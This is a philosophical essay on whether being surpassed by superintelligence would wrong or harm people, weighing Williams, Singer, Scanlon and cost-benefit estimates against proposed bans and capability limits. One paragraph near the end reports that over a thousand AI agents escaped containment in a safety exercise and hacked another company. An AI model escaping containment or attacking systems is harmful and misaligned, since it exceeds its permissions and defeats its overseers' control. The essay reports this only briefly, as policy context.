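A person who wouldn't mind being outdone by a human genius, but minds being outdone by an equally clever machine, may look like a bigot. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer repeats the charge he made famous in *Animal Liberation*, that people discount the interests of animals merely because animals aren't human. He calls this speciesism and considers it similar in important respects to racism and sexism.

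Bernard Williams wrote the best-known defence of favouring humans. He argues that humans are more important *to us*, not to the universe, which he thinks has no point of view from which anything could be important. When people hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send all the help they can without asking what those human beings are like. Racists and sexists, when challenged, had to invent facts about the intellect of black people or women, but "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support.

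Williams admits that a critic could take this as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes. But he thinks the critics' own position has no firmer basis. Asked why rationality or self-awareness is what matters, they must answer either that people happen to value these things, as they also value being human, or that the universe values them. Singer and other utilitarians often appeal to an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering impartially. Williams replies that anyone who really felt all the suffering in the world, even for a few seconds, would want to destroy the planet. Singer objected that such an observer would feel all the happiness too. That seems right, although Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, doubts that the happiness would much comfort the observer.

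Williams then imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and far better than people at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much pride in one's own species causes trouble, so they will painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some of their culture. Some humans want to collaborate and others want to resist. If the aliens concluded, after careful and fair-minded study, that things would never improve in this part of the universe until humans were gone, Williams thinks only one question would be left: "Which side are you on?" Grau quotes Singer's answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

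Many readers will find Williams's question compelling, but it gives little support to the view that losing first place is an injury. His resisters object that the aliens will manage them, reform them or get rid of them. He never suggests that the aliens insult people by being better at politics. He even calls the case fairly easy when the visitors have come only to help and people can see that they are helping. A benevolent superintelligence that didn't rule anyone would be much like those visitors.

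His starting point also rules out claiming that humans are superior. He says that we can't make sense of it being simply better for one kind of animal to flourish than another, and that if we could, it isn't clear why the favoured kind should be us, since he finds insects truly wonderful too. Grau, who defends him, adds that being human can matter morally even if some non-human has an equal or higher moral status. Loyalty of this kind gives people a reason to rescue humans first without implying that humans are superior.

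Ordinary loyalties don't depend on superiority either. A mother saves her own children from a fire before the neighbours' children, but not because hers are cleverer, and she wouldn't love them less if the neighbours' children overtook them at school. Football supporters want their team to win, but we call them loyal when they keep coming after it has dropped to second place, and we think less of those who stop.

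Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, point out that loyalty doesn't excuse every kind of favouritism. A woman who can save either her brother or two strangers from drowning may be allowed to save her brother, but she may not save one stranger instead of two because he is of her own race. They suggest that partiality is justified only when it rests on an attachment that is valuable in some way. They also discuss G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended keeping valuable things even when something better could replace them. A family might keep a shabby dining table because of the conversations they have had around it. This is an appealing reason to keep human beings much as they are, but it doesn't show that they lose value when AI surpasses them, since the family would value their table no less if the neighbours bought a better one.

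Williams can also help the defender answer debunking arguments, which assume that there are truths about value that people's feelings can miss. Kahane notes that Williams didn't believe in such truths and so had no reason to be impressed by these arguments. A defender who follows Williams can tell the sceptic that people care about humanity's rank, and that it makes no difference how they came to care. But then the defender can no longer say that people who feel fine about being surpassed are missing something, only that they care about other things.

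### Wrongs, harms and what the replies defeat

The comparison with lost privilege defeats the claim that surpassing people wrongs them, as long as the sceptic uses the sprinter rather than the duke as the example. The duke is a weaker example because he had taken something from the peasants, which could explain why he has no grievance. The sprinter took nothing from anyone and still has no grievance against a faster runner. But the comparison doesn't refute the claim that being surpassed harms people, since the duke, the Swiss voter and the sprinter each lost something they valued.

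The argument from evolution doesn't defeat either claim. At most it puts defenders in Pam's position, where they can no longer trust what they seem to see but haven't learned that nothing is there. They may then look for other reasons, as Conti has. The charge of inconsistency also fails to defeat the claims, because people may care about thinking and not about lifting. But it does show that being outdone isn't a harm in general, so defenders have to find something special about being outdone at thinking.

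Cave's suspicion about who fears AI doesn't show whether being surpassed by it would wrong or harm anyone. But the lesson of his history, that greater intelligence doesn't give anyone greater worth, comes closest to defeating the claim of harm. Anyone who accepts this principle among humans, and can't say why machines should be an exception, has to conclude that a superintelligence wouldn't change anyone's dignity. People could still lose other things, such as a surgeon's vocation or the pride a bus driver takes in what other people can do.

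## Whether the harm could justify never building superintelligence

Suppose the sceptics' replies all fail, and losing the status of most capable mind harms people even if a superintelligence serves them well and rules nobody. That harm alone would not justify never building one. People accept harms for the sake of something better, so a defender of a permanent ban also has to show that this harm outweighs the good a superintelligence could do, and that it always will.

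### An objection that engineers cannot answer

Imagine villagers who oppose a planned bridge because it might collapse and because it would replace the ferry. Better engineering can address the risk of collapse, but even a safe bridge would put the ferryman out of work.

Engineers can reduce the risk of a catastrophe from superintelligence, just as they can reduce the risk of collapse. If they cut the chance of a catastrophe from one in ten to one in ten thousand, they cut the expected harm by a factor of a thousand, and at some point most people would call the machine safe enough. The loss of status from being surpassed would be as large as before, and probably more likely, since people would be more willing to build a machine they trusted. So someone who worries only about safety should want to delay superintelligence until it is safe enough, while someone who objects to being surpassed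 has a reason to oppose ever building it.

Even so, things other than reliability could change. If people learned to raise their own intelligence, as Yudkowsky hopes they will, a machine that would surpass them today might not surpass them later. And even if the loss never shrinks, the gain could be larger. For example, a village whose only doctor lives across the river may be right to build a bridge, even if the bridge puts an end to the ferry.

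### Rank against disease and poverty

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), describes the possible gains in broad terms: "We want a future where everyone can have an excellent life." He adds that a good outcome is not guaranteed. Nobody knows how much disease or poverty a superintelligence would end, so the comparison below uses rough figures and generous assumptions.

About 5 million children die before the age of five each year. If a superintelligence prevented all these deaths and each child gained 60 healthy years, that would be 300 million healthy years for every year the machine was at work. About 800 million people live in extreme poverty. If escaping it improved each year of their lives as much as three extra months of healthy life would, that would add the equivalent of 200 million years. Divided among the world's 8 billion people, the gain is

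500 million ÷ 8 billion = 1/16 of a year, or about 23 days.

On these assumptions, a ban does more good than harm only if being surpassed by AI is as bad for the average person as losing 23 days of health every year. Few people would spend more than three weeks of each year in a hospital bed to keep humans the most intelligent beings on Earth. The calculation also leaves out cancer, dementia and most of what kills adults.

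The average doesn't show who would bear the harms of a ban. A mother in a poor country would lose a child whom superintelligence could have saved, while a professor in a rich country would still belong to the most capable species. The mother would belong to it too, but it is hard to believe she would choose that over her child.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician, Jones, who is suffering painful electric shocks in a television station. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a football match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon thought we should rescue Jones however many viewers there are, because no single viewer's loss comes close to his. If he was right, billions of small losses of status cannot together justify letting one child die. Someone who opposes ever building superintelligence because of this harm would have to argue that each person's loss is grave, comparable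 to an early death or a life of hunger, which is a much stronger claim than that being surpassed is a harm.

The defender's better reply is that the calculation wrongly assumes disease and poverty would continue without a superintelligence. The number of young children who die each year has fallen by more than half since 1990 without one. Perhaps people would end both problems by themselves in 100 years, while the loss of status would last for 10,000. If the population stayed the same, the superintelligence's advantage would then cover only one year in a hundred, and the break-even point would fall from 23 days a year to about five and a half hours, which many people might give up to avoid being surpassed.

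This is the strongest case for "never", but it relies on the machine having nothing more to offer after the first century. A mind that far ahead of people would probably keep making discoveries they couldn't. Accepting the reply would also mean letting children die in this century to protect the rank of people who won't be born for thousands of years, which Scanlon would find no easier to accept than leaving Jones where he is.

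### Consent, irreversibility and compensation

Critics often complain that AI companies haven't asked the public. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) accuses the companies of deploying dangerous technologies without people's consent. Consent matters especially for a loss of status because nobody can opt out of it. Even people who refused to use a superintelligence would no longer belong to the most capable kind of mind.

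If everyone had to agree, however, a single objector could keep the cures from everyone else. If a majority were enough, the minority would lose their status without their consent. A sick person could equally complain that she never consented to a ban, and people not yet born can't consent to either. The lack of consent is therefore a good reason to ask people before building a superintelligence, but not a reason to refuse to build one if they say yes.

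Another reason to wait is that building superintelligence may be very hard to reverse, even if somebody could switch it off, while a world that waits can still build it later. But waiting also causes irreversible losses, because people will die in the meantime whom superintelligence might have saved. And keeping an option open is valuable because we might use it one day, so someone who has already decided never to build superintelligence can't appeal to that value.

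Compensation can make up for a loss without restoring what was lost, as when a court awards money for a crushed hand. A superintelligence could make nearly everyone healthier and richer, which would amply compensate for most losses of rank. But the losers are compensated only if they receive a share of the gains, not merely because the winners could afford to pay them. Altman grants that governments may need new economic models for everyone to share in the gains.

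A defender could object that dignity, as Kant said, has no equivalent, so no amount of medicine can make up for losing it. But Kant meant inherent worth, whereas being surpassed by a machine takes away rank, and people often trade rank for other goods, as when they leave a senior post to spend more time with their children. The defender needs a kind of dignity that depends on comparison with others and yet has no equivalent, and neither Kant nor Kateb describes one.

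Some people would also object to any ban based on a view about which kind of life is worthy of human beings. Political philosophers have not settled whether a state may ban something on that ground.

### Bill Hibbard and the duty to find out

Dignity, as well as health and comfort, may count in favour of building superintelligence. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) hopes that humanity will use superintelligent AI to add meaning to people's lives "via scientific discovery, rather than to pursue a hedonistic dead end". This suggests a rival view, that dignity requires people to overcome their ignorance by the best means they have, including AI. On that view, a species that chose to stay ignorant in order to remain the most intelligent would resemble a professor who keeps a brilliant colleague out of the department and never learns what the colleague could have taught him.

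Even Kateb, who bases human stature on superiority, gives humanity the task of learning the truth about the universe. If he is right about the task, a permanent ban on superintelligence would protect humanity's rank but hold back the work that partly justifies it. Dignity would then count both for and against the ban, so even someone who says that dignity must always come before other goods would have to weigh the two sides.

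But another part of Hibbard's book makes his hope harder to share. He imagines a company called Omniscience whose AI learns a model of society from conversations with billions of customers. He compares understanding this model to finding the square root of a billion-digit number in one's head, and says that human brains have too few neurons for either. If the deepest truths of physics were that complex, people would remain ignorant of them even after the machine had learned them. People might still learn much more than they would under a ban, since some truths would surely be simple enough for them to understand.

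Hibbard also expects it will be hard to stop inequality of wealth from becoming inequality of intelligence. If that happens, the poor would be less intelligent than the rich as well as the machines. This would be worse for their self-esteem if Nozick was right that people compare themselves with one another.

### Whether narrow tools would be enough

A compromise would be to allow AI only as narrow tools. Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. He says many people want AI tools for science, medicine and productivity, and contrasts these with AI "designed to replace people". In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, he says, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

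Building only narrow tools would do little to prevent Promethean shame, since T. hid his hands from machines that couldn't think. It would also come late for mathematicians, whom AI has already surpassed at much of their work.

If people built only narrow AI tools, humans would remain the most capable minds, at least formally. Suppose one program read X-rays better than any radiologist, another drafted contracts better than any lawyer, and others did the same in a thousand other professions. None would be a more capable mind than a human being, because each could do only one thing. But the radiologist and the lawyer would be outdone just as thoroughly as if a single machine had surpassed them both. If this bothered them, humanity's formal status would be little comfort. If that status did comfort them, it is unclear what they had been afraid of losing.

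Tools would help the case for a ban in a different way, by reducing what people would lose under it. If they delivered four fifths of the gains in the calculation above, superintelligence would add only the remaining fifth, and the break-even point would fall from 23 days to under five. A defender of the dignity claim should therefore want medical AI to be as good as possible.

### What campaigners, lawmakers and companies have proposed

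People who want to limit superintelligence mostly give reasons other than status. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a call to prohibit its development. An accompanying paragraph lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction, including "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control". Dignity is only one item in this list, and nothing in the paragraph suggests that a safe and benevolent machine would injure it.

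The signatories would lift the prohibition only once most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the plan had "strong public buy-in". One signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes the statement as a call for a global ban, in contrast to the 2023 call for a temporary pause. But a ban that ends when its conditions are met would postpone superintelligence, perhaps for a long time, rather than rule it out forever. The dignity claim could affect whether the public support condition is met, since people may withhold support for any reason, including not wanting AI to surpass them.

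In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill defines superintelligence partly by comparison with humans. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system capable of disempowering humanity.

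The sponsors of a proposed ban on superintelligence cite safety as their reason. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, states that the purpose is to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the announcement also mentioned an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face.

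This reason is narrower than the ban. The definition would cover a machine that only equalled people and that anyone could switch off, and the ban would continue even if engineers learned to control far more capable machines. The dignity claim, if accepted, could justify the extra breadth and permanence, but the sponsors can also defend them on safety grounds, because a broad rule is harder to evade and Congress can always repeal it.

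OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 sounds closest to a concern for rank, because Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman don't say what the first limit would be or who would enforce it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, commented that the OpenAI principles are a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

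Their reason is that people might lose control of AI. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, meaning that it has the aims its makers intended, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Like the dignity claim, this worry would remain even if an AI were proven to be aligned. But it would fade if people found ways to monitor and steer much more capable minds. The proposal would also limit only how far machines could surpass humans, not whether they could.

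Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but finds drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity, which takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. He doesn't give status as a reason for limits either. He wants to prevent AI systems from building ever better successors without human oversight, "given our uncertainties about alignment", and that reason would no longer apply if researchers resolved those uncertainties.
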